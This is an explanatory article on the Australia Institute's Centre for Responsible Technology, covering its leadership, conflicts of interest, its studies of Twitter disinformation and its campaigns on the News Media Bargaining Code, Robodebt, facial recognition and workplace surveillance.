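# The Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Technology: founding, leadership and agenda

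## What was the Centre for Responsible Technology, and what became of it?

The Centre for Responsible Technology was a unit of the Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra. From 2019 to 2023 it campaigned for public control over digital platforms (such as Google search and Facebook), the personal data they collect, and artificial intelligence (AI). Peter Lewis, a political campaigner whose firm also runs opinion polls, founded and directed the Centre. In December 2023 he took its work to Per Capita, a think tank in Melbourne.

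The Australia Institute, founded in 1994, researches economic, social and environmental policy and campaigns on its findings. According to its *Annual Report 2020-21* (2022), it is funded by philanthropic trusts, individual donors, grants and commissioned research for business, unions and non-government organisations, and accepts no money from political parties. Its politics lean left, and its chair, John McKinnon, calls it a "progressive think tank" in its *Annual Report 24-25* (2025). Critics, some of them in the Labor Party, point to the number of its senior people who have worked or stood for the Australian Greens. Ben Oquist, the executive director when the Centre opened, had worked for the former Greens leader Bob Brown. The Institute replies that it has no party ties and that it criticises or supports any party's policies based on its research.

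### The launch

The Centre opened on Wednesday 20 November 2019. The day began with a roundtable for people from business, unions, universities, the media and non-government organisations. Lewis then hosted a public event at the Australian National University's bar with Pia Andrews, a specialist in digital government, and Mark Andrejevic, a scholar of media and surveillance. The recording is available as a podcast episode, the Australia Institute's *The People vs Tech* (2019).

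In the Australia Institute's launch release, Lewis described the spread of unregulated technology as a crisis. He blamed the assumption that technological change is good in itself and that any damage must be accepted for the sake of progress. He thought universities, government and parts of business were already doing good work on the problem but lacked a common place to share and debate it, free of the companies that profit from disruption. Oquist cited teenage game addiction, the mass harvesting of personal information, the surveillance of workers and interference in elections, and he wanted both "guard rails and red lines".

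In its 2020-21 report, the Institute also linked the Centre's founding to worry about fake news, and gave misinformation about COVID-19 as an example. The reference to COVID-19 must be hindsight, since nobody had heard of the disease in November 2019, though people were already concerned about disinformation in elections.

The release named four areas for the Centre's first work:

- helping parents to raise "healthy digital kids";
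- drawing up responsible data frameworks for organisations;
- understanding what AI would do to Australian jobs;
- rebuilding the public square, the Centre's name for the shared space, online or off, in which citizens discuss public matters.

The Centre's work over the next four years only partly followed this list. It devoted much of its effort to the public square, including a campaign over payments to news publishers and a book, *The Public Square Project*. AI was on the list only in relation to jobs, but the Centre's later submissions on AI dealt mostly with facial recognition and automated decisions about people.

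### "What is Good?"

According to the mission statement on the Australia Institute's *Centre for Responsible Technology* page, the Centre aimed to give ordinary people "agency and influence" over how network technology changes their world. Its method was to ask a simple question, "What is Good?" The question makes sense in light of Lewis's remarks at the launch. If new technology is not good by default, somebody has to decide which uses are good, and the Centre wanted the public to help decide. The statement gives much less detail on how anyone would reach an answer. It offers a set of Australian values (fairness, egalitarianism, a commitment to democracy) that are general enough for a Google lobbyist to endorse.

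In practice, democratic oversight mostly meant that regulators should investigate and Parliament should then legislate, as Lewis (2022) made clearer in his opening remarks to a House of Representatives committee on social media and online safety on 28 January 2022. He told the members that much of the thinking was already done and was waiting for government to act. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, had made 23 recommendations after its inquiry into digital platforms. By Lewis's count, only one had become law, the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, which was designed to make large platforms negotiate payment with news publishers. He wanted the others too, including stronger privacy law and platform responsibility for harmful disinformation. He also wanted an official response to the Australian Human Rights Commission's call for a temporary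 ban on facial recognition until safeguards were in place. He argued that the politicians on the committee had a duty to disrupt the platforms' business models whenever these threatened children or democracy.

Last, and less conventionally, he asked the committee to start imagining digital infrastructure that could replace the "global advertising monopolies" as the anchor of public debate. Apart from that idea, citizens have only a small role in this version of oversight, and a less direct one than was promised in the mission statement. Their representatives act for them, on advice from regulators and think tanks.

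The Centre also called itself non-partisan, and there is decent evidence for that if the word means being willing to back either side's technology policy. It supported Scott Morrison's conservative government against Google and Facebook on the News Media Bargaining Code, as Lewis reminded the committee. In a release now filed below the Centre's *Submission* on responsible AI, it took up a proposal from Barnaby Joyce, the conservative deputy prime minister at the time, for a high-level review of Facebook's effects on public health. The politicians at its own forums were less mixed. The Centre's *Past events*, which lists its online forums from July 2021 to April 2023, shows only two serving politicians as guests, Tim Watts of Labor and David Shoebridge of the Greens.

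### Who did the work

Lewis never worked full-time at the Centre. He was a journalist at *The Daily Telegraph* and a ministerial adviser before becoming a consultant, according to his speaker's note for WOMADelaide's *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*. By 2019 he was a director of Essential, a research and campaign consultancy whose polling arm is Essential Research, and the launch release made clear that he would continue there. The Australia Institute's profile *Peter Lewis* says he contributed to Every Australian Counts, the campaign for a national disability insurance scheme, and mentions his Guardian Australia column and his book *Webtopia*.

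Jordan Guiao was the other constant presence at the Centre. Monash University Publishing's *Jordan Guiao* lists him as a research fellow there who had worked as a digital strategist at the ABC and run social media at SBS, Australia's two public broadcasters. His name is on much of the Centre's written output, from a paper on facial recognition in home quarantine to the 2023 submission on responsible AI. For a session on 18 October 2023, SXSW Sydney's *Jordan Guiao* listed him as the Centre's director. SXSW Sydney's *Peter Lewis* described Lewis as its founder and gave his title as "Executive Director" in a heading that covered both Essential and the Centre. Guiao may have taken over the daily running by then, but the two entries do not make this clear.

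Some better-known people had looser ties to the Centre, and there is no sign that any of them held a post there. Andrejevic spoke at its launch. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher and author, was a guest on its forum. Rod Campbell was research director of the whole Institute and helped run daily operations across every programme.

The Centre relied on partners for much of the rest. Queensland University of Technology provided expertise on online disinformation. Two other partners provided regular panellists to join Lewis on Burning Platforms, the Centre's fortnightly forum on the politics of technology. Lizzie O'Shea was chair of Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for privacy and other rights online, and Dan Stinton was managing director of Guardian Australia. The forum, called Tech Talk until late September 2021, ran on Zoom at Friday lunchtime and was also released as a podcast.

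Sessions typically covered one topic with one outside guest. On 24 September 2021 the panel discussed "algorithms that rule Australia" with Ed Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner whose report had called for the moratorium, and Marie Johnson of the Centre for Digital Business. The topic covered facial recognition and the use of software in welfare and planning decisions. On 4 February 2022, a week after Lewis gave evidence to the parliamentary committee, its deputy chair, Watts, joined to discuss the inquiry. On 4 March, with a federal election approaching, Dan Angus of Queensland University of Technology discussed research into coordinated disinformation, replacing an unwell colleague, Timothy Graham. Walsh appeared on 29 April to discuss the amorality of AI and his book *Machines Behaving Badly*.

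### Money and overlapping interests

The Centre seems never to have published a budget. The Institute's accounts for the year to June 2021 show income of A$7.0 million, up from A$4.5 million the year before, and spending of A$568,391 on advertising and marketing and A$140,123 on polling. Those figures cover all of the Institute's work, including on coal and tax. The income statement sorts costs by type and has no line for the Centre, so it doesn't show what the Centre cost or which donors funded it.

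Essential polled for the Centre while Lewis was both the Centre's director and a co-owner of Essential. Guardian Australia publishes the firm's regular poll, the Essential Report, and Lewis's articles about the results. Essential also made the Greens' national advertising for the 2010 election and belonged to the research team for Labor's winning campaign in 2022. It is a registered lobbyist in the Australian Capital Territory, and the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Lobbyist Details* names Lewis as a company director.

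These roles sometimes overlapped. On 20 April 2022, midway through that year's federal election campaign, the Institute held a webinar on the latest Guardian Essential poll. The Australia Institute's *Transcript* (2022) introduces Katharine Murphy, Guardian Australia's political editor, and Lewis, under his Essential title, as regular panellists.

The Centre campaigned hard for the News Media Bargaining Code, with an advertisement that urged readers to lobby Parliament under the slogan "Back the Media Code". Parliament passed the Code in February 2021, but the Centre went on defending it and pressing the government to bring Facebook under it. Guardian Australia, as a news publisher, stood to gain from payments under the Code. Stinton was billed for 31 of the 36 forums listed between July 2021 and April 2023. He was on the panel on 18 February 2022, when the forum discussed whether the Code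 had worked and whether other countries should copy it.

These ties were public. The invitations always gave Stinton's job title, and the launch release listed both of Lewis's jobs. There is also no evidence that any of the ties changed a finding. The tie to Digital Rights Watch, if it had any influence, would have favoured Google, a regular target of the Centre, because Digital Rights Watch's *Donation transparency* page records A$50,000 from Google Australia in 2022/23. Still, it is reasonable to want a second source for the Centre's polling, which came from its director's own company, and for its praise of the Code, which came from a group with close links to a publisher that the Code was meant to help.

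### The move to Per Capita

On 12 December 2023, Lewis and Guiao announced that Per Capita would house their Centre of the Public Square, with Lewis as convenor and Guiao as responsible technology director (Per Capita, 2023). They thanked the Australia Institute for supporting the Centre for Responsible Technology "over the past few years" but did not explain why they had left.

Like the old one, the new centre would propose policy on control of personal data, the right to be forgotten, and the rights of workers and consumers when technology changes around them. Its other two aims were new in emphasis. It would run pilot projects to test whether citizens could take part in public life in better ways than social media allows, and it would build a lasting community of citizens connected through its own platform. The first pilot, with the Australian Disability Dialogue, was to bring together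 people in the National Disability Insurance Scheme with their families and with academics. These plans come closer to the promise of agency for ordinary people than the old Centre's lobbying did. They also fit with Civility, Lewis's discussion platform, which he introduced on Burning Platforms in June 2022 and which has since hosted the podcast's online community.

Two months before the announcement, Australians had voted down a constitutional advisory body for Indigenous people. Lewis and Guiao mentioned the vote in passing and blamed the platforms' algorithms for overpowering what they called a community consensus. They offered no evidence for the claim, which also put them on one side of a vote that had split the main parties. They did not use the word "non-partisan" in their description of the new centre.

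The Australia Institute now labels the Centre "Defunct" but gives no date or reason. The Centre's name was still in public use at the SXSW Sydney session on 18 October 2023, so it probably wound down in the eight weeks between that session and the Per Capita announcement. The contents list of the Institute's *Annual Report 22-23* (2023) has headings for two of its other centres but none for this one. This is weaker evidence of a wind-down, since it could just as well reflect a quiet year.

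Burning Platforms moved to Per Capita with its host. Per Capita reposted the September 2021 episode on algorithms under its own name, with Lewis's title amended to "Former Director", and new episodes followed. The series archive, Per Capita's *Burning Platforms*, lists 2025 guests including Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, in May and Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, in June. Walsh returned in July to discuss ways to make AI companies pay for the data they take. O'Shea and Stinton are still on the panel, though Stinton has left Guardian Australia to run HealthEngine. By April 2026 Burning Platforms was also a newsletter, and its *We Need to Talk About Progress* criticised a visit to Canberra by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

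The Institute continued to address the subject after it lost the Centre. In October 2026 its website The Point published *Governments dragged their feet on renewables to ‘save jobs’*, in which Richard Denniss, by then the Institute's co-chief executive, criticised governments for backing AI that companies build to replace workers.

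## What did the Centre find and propose about digital platforms?

The Centre published its first paper, *Distorting the public square* (Guiao 2019), in the month it opened. Guiao reviewed that year's federal election and argued that the rules on political advertising had almost entirely missed social media. Broadcasters must stop running election ads for the last three days before a vote, but this blackout doesn't apply to websites, social media or newspapers. Some television networks had got around it by running political ads on their own streaming services. Social media also allowed micro-targeting, in which a campaign combines personal data such as location, education and interests to choose exactly who sees a message. Only the chosen group sees a "dark" ad, so rivals and journalists have little chance to answer it.

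The paper reports that the Liberal Party aimed Facebook ads at fans of Toyota Hiluxes and Ford Rangers, falsely claiming that Labor would bring in a "car tax". A false claim that Labor planned a death tax also spread widely, and Facebook refused Labor's requests to remove it. The paper also describes a page called Energy in Australia, which ran pro-coal ads that The Guardian later linked to a campaign funded by the mining company Glencore. The page had met Facebook's identity rules for political advertisers, so the Australian Electoral Commission had nothing to enforce.

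These cases show how few restrictions campaigns faced, but not whether the ads changed any votes. Parties could lie in any medium during a federal campaign, not just on social media, because only South Australia had a law against misleading election ads, and it covered only the state's own elections. Since people shared the death-tax story themselves, a ban on paid ads would have stopped only part of its spread.

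Guiao tested four remedies in Essential's fortnightly online poll of 11 November 2019:

| Proposed change to the law | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make platforms ensure that political ads are factual | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Make platforms confirm that political advertisers are registered locally | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Stop platforms micro-targeting political ads | 66% | 26% | 8% |
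| Ban political ads on social media altogether | 60% | 26% | 13% |

The poll usually reaches 1,000 or more people, but the paper doesn't give the exact number for that fortnight. Most voters for each party backed all four changes. However, the question began by stating that inaccurate social media ads had run in elections and that people were calling for regulation. It included only the case for the laws and didn't mention who would decide what is factual. True support is probably lower, though with opposition at 6% to 13%, only a large bias could have reversed the result. In the Institute's release, *Public Supports Tighter Social Media Controls over Elections*, Lewis told Facebook to take more responsibility or follow Twitter, which had just announced that it would stop running political ads.

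Federal law still had the same gaps at the 2025 election. ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media* (2026) describes a study led by Dan Angus that collected ads from voters' phones and found misleading claims and covert campaigning. QUT (2026) lists its recommendations, which include a national truth-in-advertising law and the same blackout rules for broadcast and digital media.

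### Two studies of Twitter

Researchers at Queensland University of Technology did most of the work on the Centre's two Twitter studies. The first looked at false stories about COVID-19. Bruns (2020), in *Researching 'Fake News' about COVID-19*, describes the Institute's contribution, made by Rod Campbell, as support.

In *Like a virus*, Graham, Bruns and colleagues (2020) collected 2.6 million tweets with common coronavirus hashtags from 30 March to 9 April 2020. Users had retweeted these 25.5 million times. The researchers searched for pairs of accounts that had repeatedly retweeted the same posts within one second of each other. Two strangers might do this once by chance, but if they keep doing it, software is probably involved. They found 5,752 accounts, which had "co-retweeted" 6,559 times. They used a detection program to estimate how likely each account was to be a bot (an automated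 account), and described ten clusters in detail.

According to the report's cover, all 5,752 accounts were coordinating to spread "mis- and disinformation" for political or commercial purposes. The clusters described inside are more varied. Some look political, such as Turkish accounts that played up a quarrel between President Erdoğan and the mayor of Istanbul. But one consists of a marketing company's employees, whose accounts all promote the firm. Another is made up of bots that chase prize giveaways and probably picked up a coronavirus tweet only because it contained the hashtag "#win". A third is a group of openly labelled bots run for people learning to code. The one-second test is good evidence that accounts are automated, but not that they are spreading disinformation.

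For the second test, the researchers looked only at tweets promoting the theory that China had engineered the virus as a weapon. They widened the window to one minute to catch people working together as well as programs. They found 2,903 accounts with 4,125 links between them, and sorted the 30 largest clusters by hand. Twenty-eight were pro-Trump, Republican or followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The other two were a broadly pro-Democrat cluster and a group of Baloch nationalists hostile to Pakistan.

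This strong pattern shows how the accounts pushing the story presented themselves, but not who ran them or why. Partisans who follow the same big accounts and are online at the same hours could pass a one-minute test without any plan. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the report, where they write "we speculate" when suggesting motives for the Turkish accounts and leave open whether true believers or outside operators organised the bioweapon campaign.

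The report's most quotable figure, 5 million "impressions" for the bioweapon theory, is also its least reliable. The researchers added up the 50,281 retweets and likes on the 814 tweets that were still available, then multiplied by 100, using an advertising rule of thumb that one view in a hundred leads to a retweet or like. A real rate of 2% would halve the estimate. The total also includes retweets and likes from all accounts, not just the coordinated ones. The median tweet got two retweets and three likes. An earlier summary, QUT's *'Like a Virus'*, called the campaign "small but sustained", which seems about right, and added that such theories usually reach the wider public through tabloids and celebrities. The report therefore recommends digital literacy, less clickbait coverage and better access to data for researchers, as well as better detection of bots.

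In the second study, *Tweet dreams*, Whelan-Shamy, Graham and colleagues (2022) examined whether the Chinese government had run a campaign to influence Australians on Twitter. They chose two moments in 2020 when a campaign would have been likely. The first was the aftermath of Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, for which they had 54,441 tweets from late June to mid-July. The second was 30 November, when the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian tweeted an image of an Australian soldier cutting an Afghan child's throat. They collected 14,927 replies to him, about 80% of the total.

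In the first set, the researchers began with the 100 accounts that replied most often, since earlier research had linked heavy replying to Chinese state operations. These accounts had sent only 947 replies between them, more than a third of which attacked the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers then looked for accounts that retweeted the same post, posted identical text, shared the same link or replied to the same tweet within 60 seconds of each other. Seven of the ten largest retweeting clusters were critics of Beijing, mostly supporters of Hong Kong's protesters. The largest cluster was fans of the Korean pop band BTS, which the researchers called a false positive. The one-minute test in *Like a virus* is open to the same error, because enthusiastic users can look coordinated.

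They then checked which accounts appeared in both sets and found 30 that were pro-China, including Zhao's own. Some of these seemed automated, and many went quiet soon after Zhao's tweet. In the replies to Zhao, the largest cluster posted copied abuse of Australia, but other large clusters posted about Chinese human rights abuses. The researchers concluded there was no evidence of a major state-backed campaign.

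The study covered only Twitter, over three weeks and in one reply thread, and the first set of tweets came from English search terms. It would have missed a campaign in Chinese or on another platform, and could easily have missed one whose operators didn't post in bursts. It also doesn't contradict the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank that had reported Chinese influence operations on Twitter. The institute mostly studied accounts that Twitter had already suspended, and its topics, such as the Hong Kong protests, mattered more to Beijing. Whelan-Shamy and colleagues make both points, and complain that the institute's headlines overstated its findings. The Centre for Responsible Technology announced their study under a headline that left out the word "major".

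The finding is still useful within those limits, because these methods would probably have detected a large and clumsy operation in the Twitter arguments over those two events. The Centre also deserves some credit for publishing a null result on a subject where alarming findings get more attention.

### The fight over payment for news

The News Media Bargaining Code grew out of a 2019 ACCC finding that publishers depended on Google and Facebook for readers and could not negotiate fair payment from them. Under the original plan, an adjudicator would settle the price if talks failed. Both companies resisted. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, recounts in its history *Australia* that Google put a warning above its search box in August 2020 and later threatened to withdraw Search from the country. Facebook said it would stop Australians sharing news.

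Guiao took the threats seriously, warning in The Australia Institute's *Tech-xit* (October 2020) that Facebook without news would probably fill with disinformation, and that losing Google's services would hurt small businesses, schools and hospitals. He wanted the government to speed up the ACCC's other reforms and to cap the number of public contracts any one technology company could hold. He also proposed that the ABC run a social network that did not track its users or sell their data.

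Fiona Martin, in *Calls for an ABC-run social network to replace Facebook and Google*, first published by The Conversation, called the ABC idea worthy but impossible in the political climate. The ABC had just cut A$84 million from its budget and lost more than 200 staff, while Twitter had raised about US$1.5 billion from investors. The ABC had also closed its own news comments and forums, largely because of the cost of moderating them. Martin doubted that even millions in new funding would let it find and remove illegal material at scale.

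Google told a Senate inquiry that it brought Australia annual benefits of A$39 billion for business and A$14 billion for consumers, citing a report it had commissioned, AlphaBeta's *Google's Economic Impact in Australia* (2020). David Richardson, a senior research fellow at the Institute, replied in February 2021 with *Google's assessment of Google*. His main objection, summarised in The Australia Institute's *New Analysis*, is that the consultants measured Google's benefits against an Australia where nothing takes Google's place. For example, they valued the time saved by searching online at A$5.1 billion by assuming that people would otherwise go to a library, when in fact they would use another search engine.

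Another problem with the business figure is how it counts advertising, which makes up A$31.7 billion of it, according to Elizabeth Minter's account of the paper. Richardson objected that the consultants had measured this by advertisers' extra sales. A bar that sells more beer after advertising on Google also has to buy the beer and pay someone to pour it, and some of those sales would have come through other advertising anyway. These objections show that the totals are too high, but not what the right ones would be.

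They are also hard to reconcile with *Tech-xit*, in which the Centre warned in October that Google's departure would do serious damage. By February the Institute was arguing that competitors would quickly step in. Both can be true if the damage is mostly short-term, since a school that runs on Google's software would need time to switch. But the Centre was using dependence on Google as a reason to regulate the company, while the Institute dismissed much the same dependence when Google cited it as a reason against regulation.

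On 18 February 2021, days before the final vote, Facebook blocked news in Australia. It also took down pages run by health departments, the Bureau of Meteorology and domestic violence services. Facebook called this an accident, but a whistleblower later alleged that it had made the block broad on purpose. Within a week the government had amended the bill and Facebook had restored the news, and Google never left. So Guiao was right about Facebook, although the block came before the law rather than after it and was too short to test his forecast about disinformation.

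Under the amendments, a platform could avoid compulsory bargaining by signing enough voluntary deals, and would get a month's notice before the government imposed the rules on it. SOMO treats this as a victory for Facebook. Publishers did get paid, but the platforms still largely chose whom to pay. Facebook soon turned down SBS and The Conversation. In response, Lewis called for compulsory bargaining, but the government never imposed the rules.

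### A public alternative

The Centre saw the news block as proof that Australians had come to rely on a single company for their public square. Two months later, Guiao and Lewis (2021) returned to the idea of the ABC network in *The Public Square Project* and set out how it might work. Later that year, Melbourne University Publishing released a book with the same title, with essays by scholars, writers and activists gathered by the Centre.

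The paper borrows its model from John Reith, the first head of the BBC, who wanted radio to serve neither the state nor advertisers. The network it proposes would have three "pillars". People would discuss the ABC's programs on the ABC's own site, under verified profiles. They would form groups around shared interests and publish their own work there. They would also advise the government through polls, online town halls and citizens' juries. Software would still recommend posts, but using only data on what people did on the network, and only with their consent. Its designers would publish the code, favour variety and reliable sources, and judge success by what users learned and how they felt rather than by how long they stayed.

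Guiao and Lewis wrote the paper partly to answer critics of *Tech-xit*, and they answer some of the criticisms. The ABC already had logins, digital staff and a huge audience, so it would not have to start from nothing. This matters because the paper's appendix lists failed social networks, including Friendster, which once had over 100 million users. In ACS's *The ABC should become a social media platform*, Lewis called it "crazy" that the ABC ran all its online communities on Facebook.

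The paper is much weaker on Martin's main point. It agrees that moderation is the hardest problem and suggests paid community managers helped by volunteers, as on Reddit. It names possible sources of money, including a tax on digital advertising, but doesn't estimate how much the network would need. Charging vendors for access to communities of interest, another of its suggestions, would bring back some of the commercial pressure the network was meant to avoid. The third pillar creates another difficulty, since the ABC would be gathering public opinion for the same governments its journalists investigate. The paper acknowledges that the network and the newsroom might one day have to separate.

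Its polls also don't show much demand for the plan. The paper reports that 57% of Australians think Facebook has too much power, but they actually agreed that the largest platforms have too much power "and should be broken up". The polls also found that 61% wanted "better alternatives" to platforms like Facebook. Neither statement mentioned the ABC or public money.

### The Code and its successor

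The first deals under the Code lasted about three years. In 2024, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew them and said it might remove news again if the government tried to force it. Google continued with a second round of deals. By then, according to UTS's *The government's grand designs and a way forward for Australian news* (2024), the Code's formal bargaining and adjudication processes had never been used. The threat of using them had been enough to bring about the first deals, but it no longer persuaded Meta.

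The government responded with the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that platforms can reduce by paying publishers. When ministers delayed the bill in June, *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reported that the White House had called the draft "foreign extortion". Ministers introduced the bill on 13 August 2026, and Parliament passed it a week later.

The law covers Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. Each must pay 2.5% of its Australian advertising revenue unless it makes deals with eight news businesses, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. Money spent on deals is deducted from the charge. The charge now applies whether or not a platform carries news, so Meta can no longer avoid it by blocking news, as it did in 2021. The law also helps small publishers that the first round of deals passed over. AdNews'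 *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) lists extra weight for regional and smaller outlets when the levy money is shared out, and grants for the smallest.

The law comes much closer than the Code did to the compulsion Lewis had wanted since 2021. It also resembles the advertising tax in *The Public Square Project*, except that the money goes to existing publishers rather than a public network. The final negotiations favoured the large publishers. Days before the vote, the government cut the cap on one outlet's share of a platform's levy from 25% to 17%, then reversed the cut after Nine and News Corp objected, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported. Lewis and his colleagues also want AI platforms to pay, but the law does not cover them.

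## What rules did the Centre want for AI and automated decisions?

The Centre's first proposals on AI, in March 2020, grew out of a scandal over welfare debts. The Australian Human Rights Commission had asked for comment on a discussion paper about technology, and the Centre answered with a submission called *I, Robodebt*. Four months earlier the federal government had published a set of AI ethics principles that nobody had to follow. The Centre wanted law instead. According to the Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed*, it made three demands:

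- a process to ensure that AI does not discriminate by gender, race or class;
- a "Technology Impact Statement" before anyone launches new AI;
- a named human who authorises each automated decision and answers for it.

Lewis said these rules could have prevented "the recent Robodebt debacle". Readers can check this claim, because it is now well known how Robodebt went wrong.

### Robodebt and the three demands

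Robodebt was the popular name for a federal scheme, begun in 2016, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records of annual earnings. Its software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, often with payslips that were years old. If they couldn't, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

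In an invented case with simplified rules, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13. Her earnings for the year are $20,800, an average of $800 a fortnight.

| In the 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
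|---|---|---|
| Wages per fortnight | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Total debt | $0 | $3,900 |

She owes nothing and gets a bill for $3,900.

A discrimination check might well have missed this, because the formula doesn't use race or gender and gives the right answer for anyone with a steady wage. It gives wrong answers for people with uneven incomes, such as casual workers and students. The Centre's list did include class, which would have helped, but federal law has no general ban on class discrimination, so Parliament would have had to write one.

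The Technology Impact Statement looks more promising, since anyone who worked through a case like the one above would have seen the problem. But officials already had good reason to see it. The royal commission into Robodebt, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, and that the scheme went ahead without it. Officials could have ignored an internal statement as they did the legal advice. To stop the scheme, someone outside the department would have needed to read the statement and have the power to refuse approval. Lewis compared AI to cars and medicines, which need that kind of approval, but the Centre didn't specify in its three demands who would give it.

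The demand for a named human would probably have done the most good, though it depends on what that person has to do. At its height the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, which would have been impossible if an official had to check each debt before signing. If one senior official could sign for all of them, the debts would still have gone out, though the public would have had someone to blame. A name also doesn't help people much if they can't tell what is wrong with their debt. The letters gave no basis for the debts, as the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, so people could hardly challenge them. Lewis complained that victims had "no clear avenue to redress", yet none of his three demands gives them a right to reasons or an appeal.

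Robodebt did not use AI, since dividing by 26 is not machine learning, and some people object to treating it as a lesson about AI. When the royal commission reported, Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, said in a statement that the scheme had involved only human decisions that automation then magnified (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less*, 2023). Whiteford (2021), a scholar of social policy, also studied it as a policy failure. Rules on automation may still be relevant, however. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same report, that even a simple automated system carries the biases of the people and policies behind it.

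The objection does expose a flaw in the Centre's drafting. The Centre's reasons for wanting the rules apply to any software that makes decisions about people at scale, but its first two demands cover only "Artificial Intelligence" and "new AI". On an ordinary definition of AI, those two would not have applied to Robodebt. Only the third, which covers "all automated decisions", clearly would have.

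Later reformers have mostly started from automation. The federal government consulted on rules for automated decisions by its own agencies, and the Human Technology Institute (2025), a research group in Sydney, made a submission. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, welfare law scholar Terry Carney finds that the reforms made or planned since the royal commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons schemes like Robodebt arise. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would authorise automated decisions on what the institute calls an unprecedented scale, and the institute's *Our recent policy submissions* links to its warning of "another Robodebt disaster".

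### Facial recognition

The Centre's most persistent demand was a moratorium on facial recognition, an idea it took from the Human Rights Commission. The Commission wanted to suspend the technology only in decisions with "a legal, or similarly significant, effect" on a person, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition*. That would cover an arrest but not unlocking a phone. The Centre often left out these limits, and in 2020 it described the proposal as a moratorium on "development" of the technology.

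The Centre could be careless with examples too. In the Australia Institute's release *Massive Facial Recognition Hack Highlights Need to Call Pause*, it said that hackers had taken billions of photos from "an Australian start-up, Clearview AI". Clearview is an American company with an Australian co-founder, and the hackers had taken its customer list. The worry behind the release was still sound, because Clearview had collected billions of photos from social media to sell searches to the police, and Australia's privacy regulator ruled in 2021 that this had broken the law.

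The Centre had poll results to release when the Commission published its final report in May 2021. The Australia Institute's *Majority of Australians Support Limits on Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition Technology* reports the poll of 1,100 people, conducted by Lewis's own firm. It found that 55% supported a pause until safeguards were in place and 15% opposed it, while 62% supported human oversight of all automated government decisions and 12% opposed it. It's hard to know how much weight to give the support for a pause, since people who dislike police face-matching may not mind a pause, or may not have thought about what else it would stop.

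Four months later the states began using facial recognition to enforce COVID-19 home quarantine. South Australia and Western Australia combined it with satellite location to check that people were at home, and New South Wales and Victoria announced trials. The Centre opposed this and repeated its call for a moratorium, but the Australia Institute's *Government’s forced rollout of facial recognition for home quarantine needs strict limits* also set out rules for governments that went ahead. They should use only "one-to-one" matching, which compares a face with a single stored photo to confirm who someone is, and never search a crowd or a database. They should delete the images after a set time and use them for nothing else. On the last condition, the Centre noted reports that police in several states had already used COVID check-in data for routine investigations. These rules are among the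 most usable the Centre wrote, because an official could have put them straight into a contract with the app's supplier.

In June 2022 the consumer group Choice revealed that three large retail chains, Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys, were using facial recognition on shoppers. The Australia Institute's *A Moratorium on Facial Recognition Tech is Required* called for an immediate pause and privacy reform. Lewis said it wasn't enough for a shop to cite theft when the public didn't know how it stored or used the data, or whether it sold them. He again cited the Commission's moratorium, although it isn't obvious that being turned away from a hardware store counts as a "similarly significant" effect.

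Parliament never passed a moratorium, and Australia still has no law written specifically for facial recognition in shops. The Privacy Act applies instead. It treats biometric data as sensitive, so a business normally needs consent to collect them. The Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024 and, in 2025, against Kmart, which had used facial recognition to look for refund fraud. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed the Bunnings ruling. It accepted that serious crime and violence against staff could justify scanning customers without their consent, but upheld the finding that Bunnings had not told them properly. Some shops can therefore lawfully scan everyone who enters, depending on their reasons. The tribunal agreed with Lewis about secrecy, but its decision did not bring the pause he wanted.

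### Surveillance at work

Lewis had more history with workplace surveillance than with any other part of this agenda. In the late 1990s he worked for the New South Wales attorney general, Jeff Shaw, when the state passed its law on filming workers. In August 2020 the Centre made a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry on the future of work, after a roundtable with unions.

The Centre's main idea was that workers produce the data their employer gathers by monitoring them, and that workplace law should cover this data like any other output. The Australia Institute's *Time to Pay Workers for Data Produced at Work* proposes that workers and their unions be able to find out how the employer uses and stores the data. Wage negotiations would count any value the data created as a productivity gain, and workers would have a right to be consulted when the data changed the design of their jobs.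 The Centre also wanted to explore trusts that would hold the data for the workers' benefit.

The case for payment needs some idea of what the data are worth, and the Centre had little to offer on this. NSW Parliament's *Report on Proceedings* (2022) records the hearing on 29 June 2022, at which Lewis appeared with Mark Andrejevic and Toby Walsh. Lewis said that secondary markets in data were growing and that employers could sell what they collected. Asked how they were doing so, he said, "I cannot give you concrete evidence of how this is being used". He blamed the lack of regulation. He may have been right, but that is an argument for requiring disclosure before payment.

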